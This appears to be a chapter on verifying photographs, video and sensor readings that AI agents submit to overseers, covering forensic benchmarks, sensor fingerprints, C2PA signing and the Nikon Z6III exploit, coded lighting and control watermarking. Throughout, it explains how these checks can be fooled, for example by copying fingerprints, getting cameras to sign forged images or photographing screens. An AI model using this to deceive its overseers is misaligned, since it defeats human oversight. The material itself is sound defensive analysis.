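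The researchers fine-tuned three models that accept pictures and text, then asked them to name the violation or call the picture clean. The score, category macro-F1, is the average F1 score over the 11 possible answers. On new scenes with familiar kinds of violation, the models scored 64.0% to 67.8%. The researchers then tested one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, under harder conditions:

| Test pictures | Naming the violation | Deciding whether there is one |
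|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 64.0% | 94.8% |
| New objects, materials and lighting | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Violations made in an unseen way | 40.8% | 77.9% |
| People, on new scenes | 82.0% | 96.0% |

The model's score for naming violations fell by 11.6 points when the objects and lighting were unfamiliar. It fell by 23.2 points when the researchers made the violations in an unfamiliar way, even though the scenes looked like those in its training. Much of the model's skill therefore depended on how the researchers had made the pictures. An overseer who trained a similar model on known fakes could end up with a detector for one editing method.

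Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. In an earlier trial, the model labelled every impossible overlap a floating object, and it never recognised the category in which an object's shading and shadow come from different lights. Three people who judged 220 pictures also scored only 82.0% at naming violations. None of those pictures came from the harder tests, so we don't know how far people's scores would have fallen on those tests.

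All three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. Today's strongest models might do much better, and the benchmark could be used to test them. But even on the easiest test, LLaVA wrongly reported a violation in about 14% of clean pictures. At that error rate, if an agent submitted 1,000 genuine photographs, the overseer would have about 140 false alarms to investigate.

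### A renderer obeys the same laws

The main objection to all of these tests is that computer-generated pictures can pass them. The rooms in the benchmark's clean pictures never existed, but their shadows and reflections are correct because the program calculates where the light goes. Farid makes the same point about conventional computer graphics, which gets the geometry right because it starts from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The benchmark's full set took about ten hours to generate on one graphics processor, or 6.5 seconds per picture.

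So a picture that passes every test may still show a place that never existed. Making a scene look real takes more work than getting its geometry right. To fake a particular kitchen, someone would have to model its cupboards, clutter and stains well enough to convince a person who knows the room. But once the model is finished, each new view takes little work and will have correct shadows. A photograph of the robber's fake diamond would pass too, so a faker doesn't always need a computer.

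The usual reply is that failing a test can still be informative, even though passing it proves little. Shadows in an honest photograph agree without any effort from the photographer, but someone who fakes a picture with an image generator or by pasting in objects may get them wrong. If an examiner has ruled out lens distortion, a second lamp, a curved mirror and badly marked points, a clear violation means the picture is not a plain photograph of a single scene. It does not show who changed the picture or why. Esfahani and colleagues warn that their system is not "an authenticity oracle" and that a high violation score does not prove forgery or bad intent.

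How strongly a failed check suggests fabrication depends on the faker's tools. In the PDI-Bench results, 2 of the 15 real clips and half of the Veo 3.1 clips failed the mathematical checks. If those rates held generally, a Veo clip would be almost four times as likely to fail as a real one. Only 3 of the 28 Seedance clips failed, a slightly lower rate than for real video, so a failure would not be evidence of fabrication if the faker used Seedance.

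## Tying an image to a camera: sensor noise and signed capture

A computer can render a room with perfect shadows without using a camera. An overseer who has given an agent a particular camera can therefore also check whether a photograph came from that camera. The overseer can look for a faint pattern that the camera's sensor leaves in every picture, or have the camera sign each picture with a secret key as it is taken.

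### The sensor's fingerprint

A camera sensor has millions of light-sensitive elements, and small manufacturing flaws make some of them slightly more sensitive than others. This variation is called *photo-response non-uniformity* (PRNU). Its effect is multiplicative, so an element that is 1% too sensitive records 101 instead of 100, and 202 instead of 200. The pattern stays the same from picture to picture and differs between sensors, even those of the same model.

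Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, give the standard model:

*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀*K* + *Θ*.

For each pixel, *I* is the recorded brightness, *I*₀ is what a flawless sensor would have recorded, *K* is the sensor's fingerprint and *Θ* is all the other noise.

Nobody can observe *I*₀ directly, so the examiner approximates it by running the picture through a noise-removing filter, then subtracts the result from the original. What remains, the residual *W*, contains the fingerprint along with random noise and some leftover detail from the scene. To separate the fingerprint from the rest, the examiner combines several photographs from the same camera:

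*K* ≈ (*W*₁*I*₁ + *W*₂*I*₂ + …)/(*I*₁² + *I*₂² + …).

Bright photographs count for more because the fingerprint has a larger effect on them. Martin and colleagues used 30 photographs per camera.

Suppose one pixel is 2% too sensitive, and a flawless pixel would have recorded 50, 100 and 200 in three photographs. If random noise adds 2, −1 and 1, the pixel records 53, 101 and 205. A perfect filter would leave residuals of 3, 1 and 5. Dividing each residual by the recorded value gives separate estimates of 5.7%, 1.0% and 2.4%. The formula combines the three photographs and gives 1,285/55,035, or 2.3%, which is close to the true 2%.

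### Matching a photograph to a fingerprint

To test a new photograph, the examiner multiplies the fingerprint by the picture's brightness, which predicts the pattern this camera would have left. The examiner then compares the prediction with the new picture's residual. Here is an example with six pixels, all with a brightness of 100:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
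| Predicted pattern | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Residual, same camera | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Residual, other camera | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The examiner multiplies each predicted value by the residual below it and adds the products, which gives 12 for the same camera and −1 for the other camera. To judge whether 12 is large, the examiner shifts the predicted pattern one pixel at a time, wrapping it around at the end, and repeats the sum. For the same camera, the five shifted positions give −3, −1, −4, −7 and 3.

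The usual score, *peak-to-correlation energy* (PCE), is the square of the aligned sum divided by the average square of the shifted sums. This is 144/16.8, or about 8.6, for the same camera and about 0.03 for the other. Many examiners add a minus sign to the second score because its aligned sum was negative.

A real photograph has far more pixels, which makes the test much more sensitive. The score for a true match is roughly the number of pixels times the fingerprint's share of the residual's variance. In a 12-megapixel photograph, a fingerprint that accounts for one part in 10,000 of that variance would score about 1,200. Examiners usually declare a match above a score of 60.

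### The million-photograph test

That threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which tested more than a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. According to Martin and colleagues, the method recognised 97.62% of photographs from the right camera and rejected 99.9976% of those from the wrong one. At those rates, about 24 of every 1,000 genuine photographs an agent submitted from its assigned camera would fail, and about one in 42,000 photographs from the wrong camera would pass.

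If the residuals of unrelated cameras were purely random, scores above 60 would occur only about five times in 10¹⁵ comparisons, so the false matches on Flickr must have had some other cause. Cameras may share patterns because their makers process pictures similarly, and some photographs on Flickr may have had the wrong camera listed.

An FBI program called FINDCamera now uses the method. In a 2011 US trial that ended in a 45-year prison sentence, an expert witness put the false-match rate at one in a million, based on the Flickr pictures, but the overall rate in the Flickr test was 24 in a million.

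### Dark and bright pictures

People tend to upload their best pictures to Flickr, so the 2009 test probably included few that were badly exposed. Martin and colleagues took 8,400 photographs with 28 phones of ten models, a third of them normally exposed, a third too bright and a third too dark. They made the fingerprints from the normally exposed pictures, as an examiner with access to the camera would.

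| Test pictures | True matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 0.08% |
| Too bright | 82.9% | 0.02% |
| Too dark | 85.7% | 0.54% |

Most of the missed matches came from the Google Pixel 2, which accounted for four of the 28 phones. The method recognised almost none of the Pixel 2s' dark or bright pictures. For the other nine models, it recognised every dark picture and at least 87% of the bright ones. Martin and colleagues suspect that Google's own image processing was responsible. The rate of false matches also varied by model. With dark pictures, it was about 3% for the OnePlus 5 but 0.01% for the iPhone X.

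Including dark pictures when making the fingerprint raised the share of true matches found to 99.99%, but also raised the false match rate to about 16%. An overseer would do better to test the exact camera model in advance, in the lighting where the agent will use it, and to ask for another photograph if one is badly exposed.

### Phones that share a pattern

The method assumes that each sensor has a unique fingerprint. Martin and colleagues mention an earlier study of over 33,000 Flickr pictures in which this assumption failed for one camera model, the Fujifilm X-T30. When the examiners compared one X-T30's fingerprint with pictures from other X-T30s, they correctly rejected only 0.8% of the pictures.

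Such failures can happen when software adds the same faint marks to every picture from a camera model. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) investigates three iPhone 11 Pro owners whose cameras had matching fingerprints, and examines the role of portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) studies another shared pattern, found in pictures from Samsung phones.

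In October 2026, Loison, Bammey and colleagues tested whether newer phones still have individual fingerprints, in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* They used 1,200 pictures from 30 phones, half to make the fingerprints and half for testing, and compared only phones of the same model with the same software. Wrong phones often scored far above the match threshold of 60. To keep false matches to 5%, they had to raise the threshold to between 213 and 2,652, which made them miss many true matches.

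They corrected for the shared pattern by subtracting the average score that the same picture gets against the other phones. Suppose a picture taken with phone A scores 1,600 against A, 1,500 against B and 1,520 against C. With a threshold of 60, all three match. After the correction, A scores 1,600 − 1,510 = 90, B scores −60 and C scores −30, so only A has a positive score.

The table shows the share of true matches found when the false-match rate was 5%. Ranges cover three versions of the phone's software.

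| Phone | Usual score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 11.2–32.5% | 77.5–93.8% |

The individual fingerprint evidently survives the phones' processing, but the test is not yet good enough to rely on. Loison and colleagues chose a 5% false-match rate, about 2,000 times the rate in the 2009 test, because they had too few phones (at most six per group) to measure lower rates.

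The correction also assumes that the picture came from one of the candidate phones. This assumption suits an investigator with six seized phones better than an overseer, who wants to know whether a picture came from the assigned phone or from any other phone in the world. Loison and colleagues suggest trying a fixed set of reference phones instead, but have not yet tested this.

### Video

A video is not necessarily an easier source of fingerprints than a few photographs, even though it contains thousands of frames. Each frame has fewer pixels than a photograph and usually undergoes heavier compression, according to Ramos López, Sandoval Orozco and García Villalba (2024) in *Compression Effects and Scene Details on the Source Camera Identification*. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers barely notice, and much of the fingerprint is such detail.

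More footage can make up for some of the loss. In a 2007 experiment with 25 camcorders, 40 seconds of good video was enough to identify the camera. Low-quality internet video, at 264 by 352 pixels and 150 kilobits a second, required about ten minutes of footage.

Frames also differ in how much of the fingerprint they keep. Compression software stores some frames whole and records others mainly as changes from neighbouring frames. A 2011 study found that whole frames produced better estimates, so it gave them twice the weight. In a 2018 test with ten camera models, sending videos through WhatsApp made identification less accurate, especially for iPhones, though most videos still matched the right camera.

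Image stabilisation software causes a different problem because it shifts or warps each frame to hide camera shake, so a given pixel no longer corresponds to the same sensor element. In the six-pixel example, a shift of one pixel changes the sum from 12 to −3. An examiner can find a simple shift by searching for the position where the sum peaks, but warping moves different parts of the frame by different amounts. The review chapter *Sensor Fingerprints* lists lens-distortion correction and high-dynamic-range photography, which merges several exposures, as other sources of misalignment.

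### Copying and removing the fingerprint

Like a physical unclonable function, a sensor is hard to copy physically, but its noise pattern is not secret, because the camera leaves it in every picture. Someone with a few dozen of the camera's photographs can estimate the pattern as well as an examiner can and add it to a picture from elsewhere. In Plaga and Merli's terms, this is a mathematical duplicate.

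*Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, by Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, describes ways to expose such copies. A fingerprint estimated from a limited number of photographs also contains traces of their random noise. In the earlier one-pixel example, noise in the three photographs made the estimate 2.3% instead of 2%. A picture with a copied fingerprint can therefore resemble the photographs used to make the copy more closely than it should, and an examiner who has them may be able to detect this.

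This defence is most useful against an outsider who forges images from published pictures. An agent that has the camera can take new photographs that nobody else sees, so the examiner has nothing to compare.

Researchers have also studied ways to remove the fingerprint so that photographers can stay anonymous. Removal doesn't help an agent that has to show that its picture came from the assigned camera, because a picture without the fingerprint fails the check.

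### Signing at capture

Signed capture relies on a secret key instead of a visible pattern. Most camera makers that offer it follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera's software calculates a hash of the picture, a short string of bits that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one pixel. It puts the hash in a record with details of the capture, which Nikon says include the date, time and camera used. The camera then signs the record with a private key and attaches it to the file.

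The camera also has a certificate, in which the manufacturer or another issuer vouches for the matching public key. Anyone with C2PA software can recalculate the hash and check the signature and certificate without the camera or any secret, but they have to trust the issuer. If somebody edits the picture, C2PA-compliant editing software can add its own record and keep the original one.

A sensor fingerprint can survive compression, but a camera's signature no longer matches once compression changes the file. As long as the key stays secret, a signature has no equivalent of the fingerprint test's 5% false-match rate. However, a forger who has the camera may be able to make it sign a forged image.

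A signature also does not guarantee that the recorded details are true. If the date comes from a clock the owner can set, the signature shows only that the camera recorded that date. The landlord's unusual word on a card is therefore still useful.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera, the first Nikon product to have them. Nikon marketed the service mainly to news organisations and to creators who need people to trust their pictures.

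Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to misuse it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that he got around the authenticity check through the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. He first got his camera to put a valid signature on a photograph from a camera without a certificate. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, so none of it came from the camera's lens or sensor.

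Horshack got the camera to sign with the right key, without stealing the key or breaking the cryptography, because the software did not ensure that the picture had come from the camera's sensor. A person who owned the camera and understood its file format could therefore get a valid signature on a false picture.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In an email that Horshack shared with PetaPixel, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their proof too, because the signatures did not show which pictures came from misuse of the multiple-exposure mode.

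Nikon stopped issuing new certificates when it suspended the service, but cameras that already had one could still sign. Connecting a camera to Nikon's cloud service removed its certificate, so an owner could keep signing by not connecting it.

The recall also worked only if whoever checked a picture looked for revoked certificates. C2PA's software can check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do so by default, so they accepted Horshack's pictures until he turned the check on. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that some checking websites still accepted them. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used tool, to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

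Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

An overseer who accepts signed photographs should check for revoked certificates when each picture arrives and again later. Other evidence about important events would also help, since a single revocation can invalidate the signatures on months of honest work.

### Cameras that sign in late 2026

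Sony has a similar system for its Alpha and FX cameras. On 2 December 2026, Pageau (2026) reported in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* that Sony had launched Camera Verify, which lets users publish the result of a check as a web page. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the licence to sign pictures costs $24.99 a year, and users can issue one report a month for free or 30 a month for $7.99. For individual photographers, the system covers only still pictures, so an overseer who wants signed video of an agent's work would need something else.

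*Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* (Templado, 2026) describes a camera in development that has a security chip and is meant to cover both photographs and video.

Some phones also sign their pictures. Google added C2PA credentials to the camera app of its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. A signature could be especially useful on these phones, because Loison and colleagues could match only 60% of Pixel 10 Pro pictures to the right phone even with their corrected score.

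### A photograph of a screen

A prover can also leave the camera's software alone and point the camera at a screen. Suppose a tenant photographs a laptop displaying a dry ceiling. The camera really did take the picture, so the signature is valid and the sensor fingerprint is right, but the tenant's claim that it shows the ceiling is false.

Sony's cameras can record additional information at the moment of capture to show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen. Depth data can show this because it gives the distance from the camera to many points in the scene. In a real kitchen, the table might be 1 m away and the far wall 4 m away. In a photograph of a screen showing that kitchen, every point lies on the same flat surface, perhaps half a metre from the lens.

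A ceiling is harder to check because it is also flat, like a screen, but its distance from the camera can still help. By the projection formula, with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 1 m crack in a ceiling 2.5 m away and a 20 cm picture of that crack on a laptop 0.5 m away both appear 1,200 pixels long. The two photographs could look the same, but depth data would put one crack at 2.5 m and the other at 0.5 m. A landlord who knew roughly how far the ceiling should be from the camera could tell them apart. Asking for a hanging lamp in the picture would also help, because it would give the scene some depth.

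Depth data comes from the camera, so it is only as trustworthy as the software that records and signs it. It also cannot show whether a real object is the one it is claimed to be. The neighbour's dry ceiling is at the right distance, and the robber's fake diamond is as three-dimensional as the original. Sony warns that Camera Verify checks how a photograph was made, but not whether claims about what it shows are true.

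## Secret signals added to lighting, sensors and controls

Tests of shadows, perspective and reflections check for features that all real photographs share, which an image generator can learn from public pictures. According to *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026), diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, can now produce realistic shading, which makes lighting tests less reliable. A verifier with access to the scene can instead add a secret signal to it, as the inspectors of the steel container did with radio waves and moving mirrors. If a lamp in a lecture hall flickers in a secret pattern, a faker can learn what the hall looks like from other footage but can't learn how the lamp will flicker tomorrow.

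### A lamp with a secret flicker

*Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes lamps whose brightness varies slightly according to a secret code. The variation looks like the random noise in any video, so only someone who knows the code can easily pick it out.

For one pixel, the brightness in frame *t* is

*y*(*t*) = (*l* + *c*(*t*))*r* + *n*(*t*).

Here *l* is the lamp's average power, *c*(*t*) is the code, *n*(*t*) is noise, and *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the pixel from that part of the scene. The code averages zero and is unrelated to the noise, so the analyst can estimate *r* by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, summing the products and dividing by the sum of the squared code values.

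Suppose *l* is 200 and *r* is 0.5 for a wall. The table shows eight frames of a pixel on that wall and a pixel from an object that somebody later pasted into the video.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wall | 102 | 99 | 98 | 101 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Pasted object | 101 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 101 |

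For the wall, the products add up to 14, and dividing by 32 gives 0.44, close to the true 0.5. For the pasted object, they add up to −2, which gives about −0.06. The object is as bright as the wall in the video, but its result is near zero because it does not flicker with the lamp.

Repeating the calculation for every pixel produces a *code image*, which shows the scene as if that lamp were the only light. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of frames. Most experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, so a minute of video would double the ratio.

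The code varies at 2 to 9 cycles a second. Ordinary cameras cannot reliably record much faster changes, and slower changes might trigger their automatic exposure. People can see flicker at these rates if it is strong enough, so the researchers made the code weakest at the frequencies eyes are most sensitive to. When they used a coded stage light at a real event, the audience of over 100 people did not notice the flicker. The lamp cost less than $50, though the researchers had to modify its dimming circuit. A computer or television screen can also carry a code without hardware changes.

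### How edits show up

In one test, Michael and colleagues filmed a conference room with two coded lights (a lamp and a large monitor), then edited a stuffed animal onto the table in the video. The toy was dark and cast no shadow in both code images. The lamp's code image clearly showed the shadow of a real person's head, which the ceiling light had almost hidden in the ordinary video.

The code also shows when a video was shot. The analyst slides the code along the video's average brightness until the two match. Repeating this for each short stretch of video gives a graph of recording time against playing time. Unedited video produces an unbroken diagonal line, and a cut produces a jump whose size shows how much time is missing. Slowing the video down changes the slope.

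The test used a staged television interview about fake video in politics. In the edited version, the guest seemed to support using fake video to spread disinformation. The graph showed that the guest's answers came from a sound check, before the interviewer had asked the questions. The same method would expose a replay, since old footage matches an old part of the code.

A video made entirely by AI contains no code. Abe Davis, one of the researchers, says in *Combating disinformation with light* that the code images from such a video look like random variations. The analyst can draw a conclusion from this only if they know that the lamp was on at the time and lit most of the scene.

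### Compression, movement and sunlight

Michael and colleagues filmed nine real scenes with several cameras and phones. After YouTube and Reddit compressed the edited videos, the analysis still correctly identified a video slowed to 0.6 times its original speed and revealed cuts that editing software had smoothed over. Under extreme compression, the code images degrade before the timing test does, because the timing test can average over the whole frame, while each part of a code image depends on a few pixels.

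For handheld video, the researchers first stabilised the picture, which greatly improved the code images. They also filtered out large, sudden changes in a pixel's brightness, such as those from a moving mouth or a camera flash. Scenes with a lot of constant movement remain difficult.

Sunlight makes the code harder to detect because it adds noise but carries no code. In the outdoor test, the usual method of matching the whole video to the code failed. Giving more weight to shaded areas and surfaces facing away from the sun, where the lamp's signal was stronger, recovered both the timing and a code image. The analysis may be inconclusive for very dark surfaces, overexposed areas, and places the lamp does not reach.

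The main results are mostly images for an analyst to interpret, not rates of missed fakes and false alarms. An overseer would need to measure those rates before automating the check.

### A faker who knows about the code

A faker who knows that the lights carry codes must also make the video's code images convincing. Michael and colleagues argue that this is a harder version of the original problem, and that the faker has less information than the analyst. They tested several attacks in which the faker knew the method and tried to estimate the codes. Small errors in the estimate tended to leave traces of the original video or make the new content inconsistent with the rest of the scene. They do not claim to have anticipated every attack.

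The paper adds that the method would still help if the codes leaked, because a faker would have to get the light from each lamp right separately. That is easier with a full three-dimensional model of the room, since a rendering program can calculate each lamp's light separately, so the secrecy of the codes matters most against a faker who has such a model.

Even when the codes are secret, an edit is especially hard to detect if it changes only how much light a surface seems to reflect and leaves its shape alone. The steady light and the flicker then change in the same proportion, so the code image looks normal. This is a serious gap for the landlord, because a damp stain on a ceiling is largely a difference in how much light the plaster reflects. Holding up a printed photograph of a dry ceiling might also fool the check, because paper reflects the lamp's light. A laptop screen should look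 suspiciously dark in the code image, since most of its light does not come from the lamp.

Other systems put different information in the light. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) uses LEDs that switch between two colour mixtures, which cameras can tell apart but people cannot, to add a message of up to 128 bits to a 10-second clip. An earlier proposal, *Improvements to time bracketed authentication*, uses a speaker's voice to control the brightness of a lamp, so anyone who altered the sound would also have to alter the light. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the speaker's face. Its system, VeriLight, condenses the speaker's identity and facial movements into short codes and projects them near the speaker as subtle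 changes in light (Columbia Technology Ventures, *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention*). Every recording then contains a summary of the real speech, which an analyst can compare with the face on the screen.

*Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) uses optical patterns instead of a secret code. Overlapping gratings in the scene produce fringes that shift according to exact optical laws as the camera moves. The paper argues that video generators cannot currently reproduce this motion and would struggle to learn it even from many examples. The claim about learning is a prediction about future generators, whereas a good random code stays unpredictable however much a generator learns.

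### Light as a challenge in video calls

In a widely reported fraud, an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Face-swapping software can now run live on a consumer graphics card, using a single public photograph.

A person on a video call usually sits in front of a screen, which the verifier can use as a light source. In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, Gerstner and Farid (2022) change the light from the screen during the call and measure whether the caller's face changes as expected. The verifier does not have to trust the caller's screen, because if the screen does not show the change, the face will not change either.

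*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) puts a pattern on the screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. A real cornea reflects the pattern, but several of the best real-time deepfakes at the time could not recreate it at all. Those results are four years old, so the experiments would need repeating with current generators. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) instead makes the caller's smartphone vibrate and checks whether the face in the video shows the effect.

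A fast enough generator might calculate the right reflection, so some proposals also measure delay. In *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026), the verifier randomly changes the light and where the caller has to look, then checks the eye's response. A recording fails because it responds to an old challenge. A live deepfake's score falls with the square of the extra delay, so 100 milliseconds of rendering lowers it four times as much as 50.

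Delay alone is a weak signal in practice. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) reports 108 live sessions with six people, 24 impersonated identities and two face-swapping programs. The verifier asked for random gestures, which might expose errors, for instance when a hand covers part of the face. Some gestures helped little or not at all. The time taken to complete the challenges had a ranking score of 0.732, so it would put a random genuine session and a random fake one in the wrong order about 27% of the time. The measured time includes the person's own reaction time, which varies from person to person.

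### A sensor that falls silent

Many sensors send out energy and measure what comes back. Examples include radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and the magnetic sensors that measure a car's wheel speed. An attacker can mislead them from outside by transmitting a false signal. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) simulates a car braking on ice while an attacker makes one rear wheel appear to turn too slowly. The anti-lock brakes respond wrongly, and the car skids off the road.

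Their defence, PyCRA, which they first presented in 2015, switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments. If *A*(*t*) is the signal the sensor would normally send, it now sends

*B*(*t*) = *u*(*t*)*A*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is either 1 or 0. When *u* is 0, there is nothing for the wheel to reflect, so any signal that still arrives must have another source.

An attacker who is listening will try to stop transmitting when the sensor does, but the signal from an electrical coil takes time to fade. The attacker also cannot stop in advance, because the sensor stops at a random moment. The sensor's own coil complicates the check because its signal takes time to fade as well. In one of the researchers' examples, it took 15 times as long as the attacker's.

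PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict how the honest signal should fade. It then averages the squared differences between the predicted and measured signals over the silent period. If the model predicts 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 volts, and the sensor measures 1.10, 0.80 and 0.45, the average is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0)/3, or about 0.043. The researchers' model is accurate to about 0.005 volts, so an honest signal would give only about 0.000025.

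The team tested PyCRA on the toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7's wheel sensor in more than 30 experiments. At 10,000 measurements a second, it detected attacks accurately if the attacker took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Commercial coils powerful enough for the attack took much longer than 200 microseconds to stop. A verifier facing equipment that stops faster would have to measure more often, and the sensor model would have to account for changes from temperature and ageing.

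The sensor can also restart its signal at reduced strength, which makes the signal's return harder to notice. Halving the strength quadruples the time an attacker needs to detect the change with the same reliability. An attacker who reacts too soon may transmit during the silence. If the chance of this mistake is 1% at each challenge, 100 challenges would expose the attacker at least 63% of the time.

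When the attacker's delay was longer, 10 to 15 milliseconds in most cases, PyCRA could also separate the false frequencies from the real one and keep reporting the true wheel speed. In another experiment, it detected an antenna eavesdropping on a radio-frequency identification (RFID) card reader, because the antenna drew energy from the reader's field. Over more than an hour of measurements, it detected every eavesdropper close enough to pick up the signal.

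PyCRA assumes that the attacker cannot touch the sensor, its software or the object it measures. It therefore suits an overseer worried about outside interference, but not one whose AI agent can rewrite the sensor's readings. It also requires a sensor that transmits, so it cannot protect an ordinary thermometer.

### Secret noise in the controls

The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010, showed how false sensor readings can hide an attack. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges spun until they broke.

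Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay in 2009, which they later called *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and can recognise an old recording because the recorded readings do not respond to that signal. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) extended the idea from replay to any false report a sensor might make.

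Their simplest model has one quantity, such as how far a tank's temperature is from its target:

*x*[*t* + 1] = *ax*[*t*] + *bu*[*t*] + *w*[*t* + 1].

Here *x* is the true value, *u* is the command to the heater, and *w* is natural random noise with variance *σ*ᵥᵥ². The number *a* describes how much of the current deviation remains after one step, and *b* how strongly the heater acts. The controller receives only the sensor's report *z*, not *x* itself. It uses a public rule to compute a command *g*[*t*] from these reports, then adds a secret random number *e*[*t*] with variance *σ*ₑ².

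Without *e*, the sensor could report fake readings that the controller couldn't detect, without measuring the tank. It would have every command, so it could simulate a tank, add noise of the right size and report the result.

With *e*, the controller can calculate the part of each report that the known rule does not explain:

*r*[*t* + 1] = *z*[*t* + 1] − *az*[*t*] − *bg*[*t*].

For an honest sensor, this equals *be*[*t*] + *w*[*t* + 1]. The controller runs two tests over a long period:

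- The average of *r*² should be *b*²*σ*ₑ² + *σ*ᵥᵥ².
- The average of (*r* − *be*)² should be *σ*ᵥᵥ².

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 1, and the tank is 2 °C above its target. The rule gives a command of −0.6, and the secret number is +0.8. The next reading should be near 1 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2 °C. A sensor that simulates the tank without knowing the secret would expect 0.4 °C. Noise could explain the difference in a single reading, but not in a long series. If both variances are 1, the averages come out as follows:

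| Sensor's reports | Average of *r*² | Average of (*r* − *be*)² |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1 |
| Simulated, noise variance 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulated, noise variance 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Simulated, no noise | 0 | 1 |

Simulated reports with extra noise pass the test on *r*², and those with no noise pass the test on (*r* − *be*)², so the controller needs both tests.

A dishonest sensor can do better than simulate the tank, because it can measure the real one and distort its reports. Let *v* be the distortion it adds to the noise that an honest report would contain. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the reports pass both tests in the long run, the average of *v*² is zero. The proof relies on the sensor measuring only the sum *be* + *w*, not *be* and *w* separately. Any distortion correlated with *w* would therefore also be correlated with *e*, and the two tests together rule that out. Since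 *v* is uncorrelated with *w*, the average of (*v* + *w*)² equals the average of *v*² plus *σ*ᵥᵥ². The test on (*r* − *be*)² requires this total to be *σ*ᵥᵥ², so the average of *v*² must be zero.

If the system is also stable, meaning that *a* is between −1 and 1, the average squared difference between the reports and the true values is zero as well. The theorem holds for any strategy the sensor uses, and more general versions also cover several dishonest sensors working together. But it applies to averages over unlimited time, so it does not rule out a short burst of false readings after years of accurate ones. In practice, the controller would test a moving window of recent readings. In one simulation, the test statistic stayed within limits until the attack began at step 4,500, then rose steadily.

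Detecting fakes takes longer when the secret signal is weaker. An average of 200 squared noise values typically errs by about 10%, so the fakes in the table would be detected quickly. However, a secret signal as strong as the natural noise makes the temperature swing 41% more widely. Reducing the signal's variance to 0.01 cuts the extra swing to 0.5%, but the average of (*r* − *be*)² for simulated reports is then 1.01 instead of 1. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 180,000 readings, or 50 hours at one a second. Comparing the two averages would take only about 900 readings, since most of the noise affects both. The published proof covers weak signals only if the natural noise follows a normal distribution. For other noise, the secret signal must have the same strength and distribution as the noise.

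The tests also assume that the system is linear and that the controller knows *a* and *b*. A broken sensor can fail them as easily as falsified readings can. But they tie the readings to the equipment under control, which the temperature-sensitive chip in the vaccine freezer could not do. If someone moved the sensor to a different freezer, its readings would no longer respond to the commands.

### What each method depends on

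| Method | What the verifier must be able to trust | What must stay secret | Time or speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lamp | The lamp and its controller | The code | About 15 seconds of video for a code image |
| Screen light in a call | The software that chooses and checks the changes | Each change until it appears | A response before a faker can render one |
| PyCRA | The sensor and the object it measures | Each silence until it begins | Measurements faster than the attacker can stop |
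| Dynamic watermarking | The actuator, which carries out the commands | The random numbers | Enough readings for the averages to settle |

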